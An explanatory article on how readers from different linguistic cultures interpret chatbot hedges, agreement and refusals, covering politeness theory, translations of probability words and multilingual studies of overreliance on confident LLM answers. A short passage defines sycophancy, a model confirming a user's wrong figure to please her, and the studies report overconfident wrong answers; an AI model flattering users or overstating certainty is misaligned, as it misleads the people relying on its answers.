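# How users from different linguistic cultures read AI confidence, agreement and refusal

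## What hedges, agreement and refusals do in conversation

Chatbots hedge, agree and decline with a fairly small set of stock phrases, and speakers of different languages may take the same phrase to mean different things. Linguists study such differences in cross-cultural pragmatics, which compares how people in different *linguistic cultures* use language in context and what they mean by it. A linguistic culture is a group that shares a language and habits of using it. Most of this research concerns conversations between people, and researchers have only recently begun to ask the same questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

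In an invented example, a woman who plans to open a bakery tells a chatbot that her food permit will take two weeks, so she can open before the holidays. She asks whether the plan works and asks the chatbot to write a reference letter in her former employer's name. It replies: "That's a great point about the holidays. I think the permit takes about six weeks. It might be better to ask your employer to write the letter."

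"I think" is a *hedge*, a phrase that lowers the certainty a speaker expresses. The baker may take it as a sign of doubt and ring the city office to check. She may also take it as tact, since the reply has just contradicted her, and treat six weeks as settled. "That's a great point" could be an endorsement of opening before the holidays or just a courtesy before bad news. The reply's last sentence could be a refusal, even though it doesn't contain the word "no". English speakers also give advice in this form, and if the baker reads it as advice, she can ask again and expect to get her letter. All of these readings are reasonable, and they lead her to do different things.

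### Literal and implied meaning

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how one sentence can support several readings. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, and called the implied part an *implicature*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice gives the example "Could you close the door?" This is literally a question about ability, but hearers usually close the door instead of answering "yes."

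Grice assumed that people in conversation normally cooperate, so that each remark suits the purpose of the talk. Under this Cooperative Principle he set out maxims, which are roughly that speakers should give enough information and no more, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for an explanation, called an implicature, that is consistent with the speaker still cooperating.

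The baker can reason this way about "I think the permit takes about six weeks". Without "I think", the answer would have been shorter and more informative, and a cooperative speaker who knew the figure would have given it that way. So the speaker probably does not know. But she could equally well conclude that the speaker knew and added "I think" to soften a contradiction. The maxims don't determine which explanation is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists this indeterminacy among the problems of theories like Grice's, along with the fact that speakers often have other goals, such as politeness.

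Some implied meanings are attached to particular words by convention, so listeners don't have to work them out. The University of Washington's *Grice*, a set of course notes, gives the example "She is poor, but she is honest", where "but" conventionally implies a contrast. An implicature that at first depends on the situation can also become an idiom over time. "Can you...?" has mostly become one in English, where people hear it as a request without having to infer anything. People learn idioms one by one, so a speaker of another language may well know every word in an idiom and still miss its meaning.

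### The two jobs of a hedge

A hedge can express doubt or soften something unwelcome. *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) treats hedges as markers that weaken an utterance and connects them with refusal, disagreement and criticism, the acts most likely to cause friction.

Some hedges in recorded conversation soften a statement without expressing doubt. Chen's *Chinese Politeness* reproduces an exchange in which one person invites another over for a cup of coffee. The other thanks the host and says, "I don't think I can make it this morning", then explains that an advertisement is running in the paper and someone has to stay near the phone. The guest is declining, and "I don't think" softens the refusal. A host who took the phrase literally might think the guest could still come.

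The two jobs can also mix in one phrase. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a second-hand source, describes an experiment that included a scenario about a friend's shares losing their value. Speakers conveyed a lower probability when they meant to be tactful or cautious than when they meant to inform. If that holds generally, a hedge can understate what the speaker believes, and a hearer has to guess by how much. (How readers in different languages put numbers on such words is a question with its own literature.)

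Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge opinions. According to Leech and Larina, in *Politeness*, English speakers often soften their opinions with "I think" or "I guess", while Russian speakers do so less. In some situations, a Russian can say "You are wrong", or even "I categorically disagree", without anyone minding. Japanese speakers soften disagreement even more than the British do. Russian readers may be less used to reading "I think" as a courtesy, and so more likely to read it as doubt. This is an inference from how people speak. Leech and Larina argue from examples, some of them from Larina's own collection, and did not test how readers interpret a hedge.

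### Face

The usual explanation for why corrections and refusals need softening starts from *face*, the public self-image that people try to protect, for themselves and for others. The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the term into the study of conversation. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general theory of politeness on the idea of face, first in 1978 and then in an expanded version in 1987.

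Brown and Levinson divided face in two. *Negative face* is the want to act without interference from others. *Positive face* is the want to be approved of, in the sense that at least some other people find one's own wants desirable. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other, and they called these face-threatening acts. Disagreement threatens the hearer's positive face because it withholds approval from the hearer's opinion. A refusal withholds approval from something the hearer has asked for, and it may also threaten negative face, since it can block what the hearer was trying to do.

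A speaker facing such an act can perform it baldly, soften it to some degree, or avoid it altogether. Brown and Levinson proposed that the choice depends on the weight of the act, which they wrote as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act counts as in that culture. The heavier the act, the more softening it calls for. With a chatbot, the values of D and P are unclear. One user may see it as a tool that works for them, and another as an expert they are consulting. These two users could differ over how much softening a correction needs even if they share a linguistic culture.

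Studies of recorded talk fit this picture fairly well. Chen summarises work in conversation analysis, which examines transcripts turn by turn, and reports that people agree quickly and simply. When someone remarks that it is a beautiful day, the other person says, "Yeah it's just gorgeous". Disagreements and refusals come after a delay and an "uh" or "well". They include explanations and often start with a token agreement such as "I agree, but...". Early analysts described this pattern without explaining it, but Chen, following Brown and Levinson, attributes it to face. An exception supports this explanation. When a speaker says "I'm so dumb", the expected response is to disagree, because agreeing would damage the speaker's face.

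Token agreement also makes "That's a great point" hard to interpret. In speech, a pause or a doubtful tone can signal to the listener that a "but" is coming. A chatbot's typed reply has neither, so the reader has to decide from the wording alone.

### Objections to face theory

Critics have long objected that Brown and Levinson mistook Western individualism for human nature. In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, Matsumoto (1988) drew on Japanese to argue that the wish to preserve one's own territory "seems alien to Japanese". On this view, people understand themselves first as members of a group and mainly want to acknowledge their place in it properly.

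Matsumoto's examples are hard to fit into the theory. Saying "Today is Saturday" threatens nobody, yet a Japanese speaker must still choose among forms ending in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, according to their relation to the hearer. The standard greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu* is literally a request that the hearer treat the speaker favourably, and it is polite even though it imposes on the hearer.

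Sachiko Ide generalised the point in 1989 by distinguishing *volition*, in which a speaker picks a strategy to get a message well received, from *discernment* (in Japanese, *wakimae*), in which a speaker speaks as rank, role and setting require. Brown and Levinson had described mostly volition. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide later traced discernment to the many Japanese expressions that mark a speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self that separates in-group from out-group.

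Chinese raised a similar difficulty for Brown and Levinson's theory. Haugh (2005) includes Gu's 1990 study of Chinese in a long list of works, most of which hold that its emphasis on freedom of action is Anglo-American. In the Chinese hospitality ritual that Leech and Larina describe, a guest should decline an invitation several times before accepting, and the host should keep inviting. Pressing someone who has said no seems to threaten negative face, but here it is good manners. In Chen's comparison of replies to compliments, Brown and Levinson's theory accounted for what American English speakers said, but a rule of modesty accounted better for the Chinese replies.

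Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* is the fullest reply on the Japanese evidence. Pizziconi accepts that Japanese speakers use politeness markers where nothing threatens face, and calls that a real gap in the theory, but rejects the claim that personal territory is foreign to them. English speakers turn "John's plan is not good" into "I don't think John's plan is good". Japanese speakers similarly turn "you are overexcited" into a negative question, roughly "aren't you overexcited?" Pizziconi concludes that the devices work alike in both languages, and that cultures differ in what counts as losing or gaining face and in how openly people must attend to it. Pizziconi also notes that Ide and colleagues had claimed discernment as the basis of politeness for all human speakers, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as peculiar to Japanese.

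Leech and Larina call the choice between universalism and relativism a false one, and treat the "collective" East and "individualist" West as positions on a scale. Brown and Levinson had already written in 1978 that the application of their principles differs systematically across cultures and groups within them.

Pizziconi's examples seem enough to show that "alien" is the wrong word. They don't refute the "Saturday" example, which matters for chatbots because a model writing Japanese has to choose a level of formality even when it states a bare fact, and the English sentence doesn't indicate which level to use. Translating "I think" into Japanese therefore changes more than the hedge, and when a researcher compares reactions, a Japanese reader may be judging the formality of the verb ending.

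### Pragmatic failure

In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas called the resulting misunderstandings *pragmatic failure*. Shleykina (2021) quotes a definition of the term as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said". The hearer understands the words but not what the speaker intends by them. Thomas distinguished two kinds of pragmatic failure.

*Pragmalinguistic* failure occurs when a phrase is taken with the wrong force in another language. Thomas's example, which Leech and Larina repeat, is a teacher asking, "Would you like to read?" This is a polite instruction in an English classroom, but students in a Russian classroom often answered "no, I wouldn't". They didn't mean to be rude and thought the teacher was asking what they preferred.

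*Sociopragmatic* failure happens when people judge differently what a situation calls for. Leech and Larina give the example of the discussion after a guest lecture. In Western countries, audience questions and opinions are a compliment, and a speaker who gets none may think the talk failed. In Japan, and to some extent in China, listeners may feel it is impolite to offer an opinion that differs from an honoured speaker's. A visiting lecturer can therefore misread the audience's silence even if they understand every word spoken.

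The bakery reply could fail in both ways. A reader unused to refusals phrased as advice would take "It might be better to ask your employer" as advice. Another reader might recognise the refusal but find it evasive, believing that a machine should say no plainly. Rewording the sentence would help the first reader, but to address the second reader's objection, the developer would have to decide how open a refusal should be.

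Thomas also observed that people attribute a grammatical mistake to limited proficiency but hold a pragmatic failure against the speaker as a person. Chatbots seldom make grammatical mistakes in widely used languages, so a reader gets little warning that a phrase may reflect English habits and may well conclude that the model is unsure or insincere. This does not mean the reader has failed. Shleykina reconsiders the notion of pragmatic failure for English as a lingua franca, where people use English with one another as a second language and no native speaker's norm obviously applies. Many people also use chatbots in English as a second language.

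### Calibration, sycophancy and RLHF

*Calibration* is the match between the confidence an answer conveys and how often such answers are right. If a model's answers containing "probably" are right seven times in ten, they are well calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean about 70%. The same answers convey too much confidence to a reader who takes "probably" as mere politeness.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. "That's a great point" is ordinary courtesy when the model then corrects the baker's figure of two weeks to six, but it would have been part of a sycophantic answer if the model had confirmed the two weeks.

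*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Developers pay raters to compare answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer softened corrections, the chatbot learns to soften its corrections for all users.

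### Language, culture and nationality

Statements like "Russians are direct" conflate language, culture and nationality. A language is a system of words and grammar, a culture here is a set of shared habits and expectations about using it, and nationality is membership of a state. The three often do not coincide. Indians and Americans may both read a reply in English but bring different habits to it, and Switzerland has four national languages. Usage also varies within a language and within a culture. Pizziconi points out that the debate over "Japanese" politeness is really about the Tokyo-based standard variety, and Leech and Larina warn that their own generalisations may fail for groups within a culture.

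Suppose a researcher shows English replies to Americans in the United States and Japanese translations to Japanese people in Japan, and finds that the Japanese readers trust hedged answers less. The translated hedge may be weaker or stronger than "I think". Japanese readers may have different expectations about how an adviser should speak. The cause could also be a national difference unrelated to conversation, such as how long people have had a particular chatbot or what newspapers have written about it. Language, culture and nationality all differ between the two groups, so the result fits each explanation equally well, and a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

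To separate the effects of wording, culture and country, a researcher has to keep at least one of them constant. Giving the same English text to readers in India, Nigeria and the United States keeps the wording constant while culture and country vary. Giving bilingual readers the same reply in both their languages keeps the person and the country constant. But these readers may have different expectations in each language, so a difference in how they read the two versions could come from those expectations or from the translation. Adding readers who know only one of the languages, and asking everyone how certain and how polite each phrase sounds, would narrow down the cause further.

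## How readers in different languages turn uncertainty words into probabilities

To find out what "likely" means to people, researchers usually show them the word, alone or in a sentence, and ask for a probability between 0 and 100%. Some also ask for a lower and an upper bound, and others show a probability and ask for a word. Researchers used these methods on human texts for decades before anyone applied them to AI answers, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

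Group averages look sensible. For "likely", *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports an average of 72% in a 1967 study and a 1982 study in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement between populations on most words. The exception was "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%.

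Individuals differ much more than the averages suggest. Literature reviews summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person is fairly consistent, but one may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. People also give a higher number when the same word describes something very bad, perhaps because they suspect a tactful speaker of understating bad news. A bare list of words removes most of that context, so these studies measure how much doubt a word conveys but provide little evidence about whether readers would take it as politeness.

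### "Likely" in London and Jinan

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability above 66%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so each word needs a translation that readers will understand as the same probability.

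In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) tested whether the Chinese terms met this standard. They recruited 110 first-year psychology students at University College London and 84 at Shandong Normal University in Jinan. Each student saw the IPCC's seven terms one at a time in their own language, imagined an expert using each term to describe a future event, and gave a single best estimate of the probability it conveyed. The students saw no climate statements or table of official meanings.

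Both groups gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the Chinese students went much further. Leaving out "about as likely as not", their answers lay on average 19.59 percentage points from 50%, against 31.96 for the British students. The difference was clearest for the high terms:

| IPCC term | Official meaning | Median, Chinese students | Median, Jinan park visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
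| Virtually certain | above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The typical Chinese reader took "likely" to mean a 50% chance, the same as "about as likely as not". Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven terms in the IPCC's order, and only 37% of the British students did.

The Chinese answers were also more spread out. The middle half of the answers to a term covered 25.9 points on average in China and 13.5 in the UK. This comparison used only seven terms and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

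Two universities can differ in ways unrelated to language, so Harris and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park, London, and 105 in Quancheng Park, Jinan. The Chinese medians hardly changed (last column of the table). The overall gap between the countries shrank, however, with responses 18.77 points from the midpoint in Jinan and 24.07 in London, and it became statistically marginal once the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. For the low terms, Londoners now disagreed with one another more than people in Jinan did. The researchers overheard one participant choose a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

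The wider spread in China therefore looks doubtful as a general finding. The finding that Chinese readers assign "likely" a low probability is much firmer, because it appeared in two quite different samples. The IPCC translates "likely" into Chinese as 可能 (*kěnéng*). Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers used this word for probabilities anywhere from 20% to 95%.

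### The same pull in 24 countries

A much larger survey, published by Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson in 2014, seems at first to point the other way. It covered 25 samples and 17 languages, in 24 countries according to Fordham University. As Budescu (2016) describes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", then estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, they gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people put "very likely" at around 70%. Budescu calls the patterns "remarkably stable across all samples and languages".

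The two results are compatible, because the error was stable in direction but not necessarily in size. The British and Chinese students also both erred towards 50%, and Harris and colleagues found a difference in how far each group went. People in 17 languages could all read "very likely" as less than 90% and still differ by 20 points. They probably did differ to some extent, since Budescu reports that adding numbers to the sentences made the readings more similar across languages.

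The designs differed too. Budescu's participants read whole sentences about the climate, and even the group that saw words without numbers beside them had the IPCC's table of meanings, so a Chinese reader unsure about 可能 could look it up. Harris and colleagues accept that they might not have found the same gap under those conditions, but they doubt their main conclusions would have changed, because Budescu's participants also varied a great deal.

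The pull towards 50% also has explanations other than a universal timidity about probabilities. The IPCC chose the official ranges, and Budescu argues that those for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are too narrow and too extreme for ordinary usage. When Budescu and colleagues redrew the ranges from Americans' everyday readings of the words, about 40% of British and Australian estimates fell inside them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of the pull may also come from averaging. Nobody can answer above 100%, so stray answers for a phrase like "virtually certain" all fall on the low side and bring the average down.

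### Printing numbers beside the words

Budescu and colleagues also tested a remedy, and since they assigned people to the two formats at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the format caused it. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with the table available separately. The other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The share of estimates that agreed with the official meaning rose for all four terms:

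| Term | Words, with a separate table | Words with the range beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

A table at the front of a report defining its uncertainty words evidently helps much less. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers often ignore such guidelines, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the benefit of a table as slight. Harris and colleagues also argue that a numerical range doesn't need translating.

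Printing the range in the same sentence produced a large gain for such an easy change, but 63% of the estimates for "very likely" still fell outside the range. Readers seem to combine the number with their own sense of the word, or with what they already believe about heat waves.

### Translation or culture

Some of the Chinese–British gap comes from a translation error. The Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely" as 不可能 (*bù kěnéng*), which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues called this a mistake and used their own translation, 不大可能, in the comparisons above, so the error doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

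The Chinese summary of the IPCC's 2021 report (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021, *气候变化2021*) still translates "unlikely" as 不可能, literally "impossible", and gives the intended range of 0–33% in a footnote. It reports that warming is "unlikely" to exceed 2°C if emissions are low. A reader who takes the Chinese word literally will conclude that low emissions rule out warming above 2°C, when the IPCC allows up to a one-in-three chance of it.

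Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants saw a phrase describing their chance of drawing an orange tile and winning a prize, then coloured in squares on a 10 by 10 grid to match it. Estimates for seven of the 18 Mandarin phrases differed significantly from those for their English equivalents. For "probable", "likely" and "probably", the Mandarin speakers' estimates were 22 to 25 percentage points lower than the English speakers'.

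French and German readers also rated "likely" 20 and 26 points lower than English readers did, but the translators had rendered it as *possible* and *möglich*, which both mean "possible". *Wahrscheinlich* is a closer German word. The translators used it for "probable", and German readers' ratings of it did not differ significantly from English readers' ratings of "probable". So the 26-point gap reflects the translators' choice of word and doesn't show that Germans are more doubtful. The same may have happened with 可能. If 不可能 means "impossible", 可能 is close to "possible", the word English speakers agree on least.

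An older explanation is cultural. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* compared students in Britain with students in Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia, and found that those in Britain made finer distinctions between degrees of uncertainty, in both words and numbers. Neither the probability words available in Indonesian nor how well the Malay students understood English ones explained the difference. *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking* (Wright and Phillips, 1980) found that such Asian–British differences were larger than those between religions, occupations or sexes.

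A general habit of this kind fits the low Chinese reading of "likely", but it fits Rakotondravony and colleagues' results badly. Their Mandarin speakers rated "highly likely" 13 points higher than their English speakers did, and "chances are slight" 14 points lower, so they were more extreme on those phrases. The Mandarin speakers also agreed with one another relatively well when choosing a phrase for a given grid. The problem seems to be particular words in the upper middle of the scale. Better words may be hard to find, because the three Mandarin translators each proposed a different translation for eight of the 18 phrases, which happened for only one phrase in German.

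Accounting researchers have done the most to separate the effects of translation and culture. Under international accounting standards, words such as "probable" determine what a company must record, so it matters whether accountants in different countries read them alike. Harris and colleagues trace the evidence back to Davidson and Chrisman, who compared uncertainty expressions across languages in international standards in 1993 and in Canadian ones in 1994. They cite this work and later studies by Doupnik and Richter as evidence that both translation and culture produce differences.

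Doupnik and Richter's *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (2003) has the clearest design. They surveyed American accountants in English, and surveyed German-speaking accountants in German, English or both. They compared the Americans with German speakers who read the same English terms to isolate the effect of culture, and compared German speakers who read German with those who read English to isolate the effect of translation. They also compared Germans with Austrians and Swiss to see whether nationality mattered among people who shared a language. They found both a translation effect and a cultural effect, and the cultural effect was more pervasive.

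In a 2004 follow-up, Doupnik and Richter placed the terms in accounting contexts and found that German accountants usually read them, including "probable", more conservatively than Americans. This suggests a narrower sense of "culture" than usual, because accountants learn how cautious to be from their profession, and German and American accountants trained in different traditions. Some German speakers also read the terms in English, and the experiments in *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* indicate that reading in a foreign language by itself changes how people interpret such terms.

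Training may matter most. Salleh, Gardner and colleagues, in *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, gave ten English terms to accounting students at British universities and found no significant difference between those whose native language and culture were Chinese and those whose were English. The students shared a language of instruction, a syllabus and a set of words. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the groups were identical, and Chinese students who choose to study in Britain are not typical of readers in Jinan. Still, if growing up in China fixed how a person reads "likely", the results should have shown some sign of it. It seems more plausible that the Chinese words themselves account for much of the gap Harris and colleagues found.

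### Differences within a language

Even the best-established differences between languages are modest compared with the differences between individuals. When Harris and colleagues combined their two studies, Chinese answers were on average 16.30 points from the midpoint and British answers 26.45. But country explained only about 4% of the variation among people that remained after accounting for gender, age and type of sample. Knowing that a reader is Chinese is therefore little help in predicting how cautiously that person reads probability words in general.

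Speakers of the same language disagree widely about what probability a phrase conveys, even when they have similar backgrounds. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports enormous differences within a homogeneous Dutch sample and concludes that a table converting Dutch phrases into numbers is not feasible. People who regularly made and communicated probability estimates agreed with each other no more than other people did.

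Blum, Thérond and colleagues (2019), in *New developments in language issues in accounting regulation*, surveyed the same people in French and in English and found that the probabilities they assigned to uncertainty words changed with the language. The probabilities also varied in a control group surveyed in only one language, so at least some of the change probably reflects how vague the words are rather than translation.

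The topic of a sentence can matter about as much as its language. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of medical studies, puts the average for "very likely" at 84%, compared with the 70% or so that most people gave it in IPCC sentences. The participants and methods also differed, so the gap of about 14 points can't be attributed to topic alone, but it is similar in size to many of the gaps between languages.

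Language can matter a great deal for particular words, though. The gaps of 20 to 26 points for "likely" are about as wide as the range containing the middle half of the Chinese students' answers for a typical term. Rakotondravony and colleagues detected no significant difference among their five languages on other phrases, including "almost certain" and "chances about even", but with 50 people per language they could have missed small ones. Evans explains in *Language, translation and accounting* that such close matches are uncommon because exact equivalents exist almost only among technical terms that specialists created to match. The IPCC tried to turn everyday words into such terms, but most readers kept using the everyday meanings.

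## When users rely on a hedged or a confident AI answer

We can't predict what a reader will do from the probability she attaches to a phrase alone. The baker may take "I think the permit takes about six weeks" to mean a 70% chance and still not call the city office to check, because 70% is good enough for her plans. Researchers use *reliance* to mean acting on a model's answer without checking it, and they measure it by letting people choose between using an answer and looking it up.

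Most of these experiments used English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) made the fullest comparison between languages, using a task first tried on Americans.

### Experiments in English

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but...".

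First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The benefit came mostly from questions the AI got wrong. On those, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0% of the time when the AI hedged and 43.6% when it didn't. People without AI got 64.7% right, so hedging reduced overreliance, but much of it remained.

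Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability, to make the system appear thoughtful, or because its makers didn't want it to give medical advice. These readers had less reason to check, since a hedge added for legal reasons is little evidence of whether the answer is right. Even within one country and one language, some people don't read a hedge as doubt.

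Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, designed a simpler task that isolates the wording. Participants saw a hard question about a capital city and only the beginning of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. Because they couldn't see the answer and were unlikely to know it, they had little besides the phrase to base their choice on.

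The 25 American participants relied nearly 90% of the time on answers with *strengtheners*, phrases such as "I'm certain it's..." that express greater certainty. They also relied nearly 90% of the time on *plain answers*, such as "The answer is...", which contain no *epistemic markers* (hedges, strengtheners and other phrases that show how sure a speaker is). When an answer was hedged, they looked it up about 90% of the time.

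The figure for plain answers probably matters most for everyday use. Zhou and colleagues put ordinary questions to nine models from 2023, and only about 5% of the answers contained any marker. A user who treats plain answers as confident will therefore treat nearly every answer as confident.

### What models wrote in five languages

Rathi and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering school and professional subjects. Model answers rarely include expressions of certainty or uncertainty unless the prompt calls for them, so each prompt contained ten worked examples, five with certain phrases and five with uncertain ones. Crowdworkers had supplied these phrases in each language. Three annotators per language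 then sorted GPT-4o's phrases by strength into weak (the hedges), moderate and strong (the strengtheners).

Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's marked answers in Japanese and only about 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Rathi and colleagues point out that this roughly matches linguists' reports that Japanese speakers often hedge by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners.

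GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong about 11% of the time in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller Llama model, the error rate ranged from 38% in English to 77% in German. Llama's answers were about equally accurate whichever kind of marker they carried, so its markers were almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. GPT-4o's markers were slightly more useful, because its strongly worded answers were right somewhat more often than the rest.

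Rathi and colleagues count errors in strongly worded answers as overconfidence, and find more of it outside English. For GPT-4o, though, the gap between languages may have little to do with how it used confidence markers, because the model was less accurate in Japanese generally. Its overall error rate was 19% in English and 23% in Japanese, and the error rate among its strongly worded answers was also about four points higher in Japanese.

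### The reliance task

For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom reported an advanced level in both that language and English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages randomized. They again saw only the beginning of the AI's reply, and could choose "Use the AI's response" or "I'll look it up myself later".

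The replies in each language used 5 hedges, 15 moderate phrases and 5 strengtheners from the models' output, and 5 plain answers that the researchers wrote. Since the same people chose in both languages, a difference between the languages can't simply mean that Japanese speakers trust AI more than other people do.

The Japanese bilinguals relied more on answers in Japanese than in English for all three kinds of marker, including hedges. The French and German bilinguals showed no significant difference between languages for hedges and moderate phrases. The German bilinguals relied somewhat less on answers with strengtheners in German than in English, and both the French and German bilinguals relied slightly less on plain answers in those languages than in English.

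### Overreliance risk

To combine the two halves of the study, Rathi and colleagues defined *overreliance risk*, an estimate of how often a user would rely on a strongly worded answer that turns out to be wrong:

overreliance risk = share of strengtheners that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

Out of 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a user reading in English would accept about 7.5 wrong ones (66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%), and a user reading in Japanese would accept about 11.7 (78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%).

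| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

The risk for GPT-4o is 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English, and readers' behavior accounts for the smaller part of the difference. Readers relied on Japanese strengtheners 1.19 times as often as on English ones, while the model's strongly worded answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese as in English. The English reliance rate averages all three bilingual groups, so the 1.19 ratio, unlike the rest of the study, doesn't compare the same people in two languages.

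A high risk on this measure doesn't always mean that people relied too much. Zhou and colleagues scored their interactive version of the task by giving a point for relying on a right answer, taking one away for relying on a wrong one and giving nothing for looking it up. By that scoring, 100 strongly worded GPT-4o answers would earn the Japanese readers about 55 points and the English readers about 51, because the Japanese readers would also accept more of the right answers. If a mistake does much more harm than a correct answer does good, as can happen with medicines, the English readers would do better. With the smaller Llama model, 70% of the strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong, so relying on them would lose points even under the original scoring.

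### Why more hedging in Japanese did not protect users

Rathi and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's much heavier hedging in Japanese does not make Japanese users safer, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. The extra hedges led to less checking than an English speaker would predict.

The overreliance risk can't show by itself that hedging gave little protection, because it leaves out hedged answers and how often users see strongly worded ones. In English, strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers, so a reader would accept about 3.1 confident errors per 100 marked answers. In Japanese they made up at most 41%, so a reader would accept up to 4.8. But if the true share were 20%, the figure would be 2.3, lower than in English. A Japanese user could thus face a higher risk from each confident answer and still accept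 fewer confident errors overall. Whether hedging gave little protection depends on how people responded to the hedges themselves.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges because hedges are so common in Japanese. They did not test this explanation, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how it could work. As an invented example, suppose 100 people are sure of their answer to a question and 100 are unsure. In one linguistic culture, 10 of the sure people and 80 of the unsure people hedge. Of the 90 who hedge, 10 are sure, so a listener who hears a hedge should put the chance that the speaker is sure at about 11%.

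In the second linguistic culture, 60 of the sure speakers hedge out of habit or modesty, and 90 of the unsure ones do. Now 60 of the 150 people who hedge are sure, which is 40%. Written as a formula:

P(sure | hedge) = P(hedge | sure) × P(sure) ÷ [P(hedge | sure) × P(sure) + P(hedge | unsure) × P(unsure)]

| Invented example | Sure speakers who hedge | Unsure speakers who hedge | Chance of being sure after a hedge | Chance of being sure without a hedge |
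|---|---|---|---|---|
| First culture | 10% | 80% | 11% | 82% |
| Second culture | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

This difference can change what a listener does. Suppose sure speakers are right 90% of the time and unsure speakers 40%. A hedged answer is then right 46% of the time in the first culture and 60% in the second. Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring, a listener who reads the hedge correctly should look the answer up in the first culture and rely on the hedged answer in the second.

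A hedge is a weaker sign of doubt when speakers also hedge about things they are sure of. If people in the second culture hedged more only because they were unsure more often, a hedge would still distinguish unsure speakers from sure ones.

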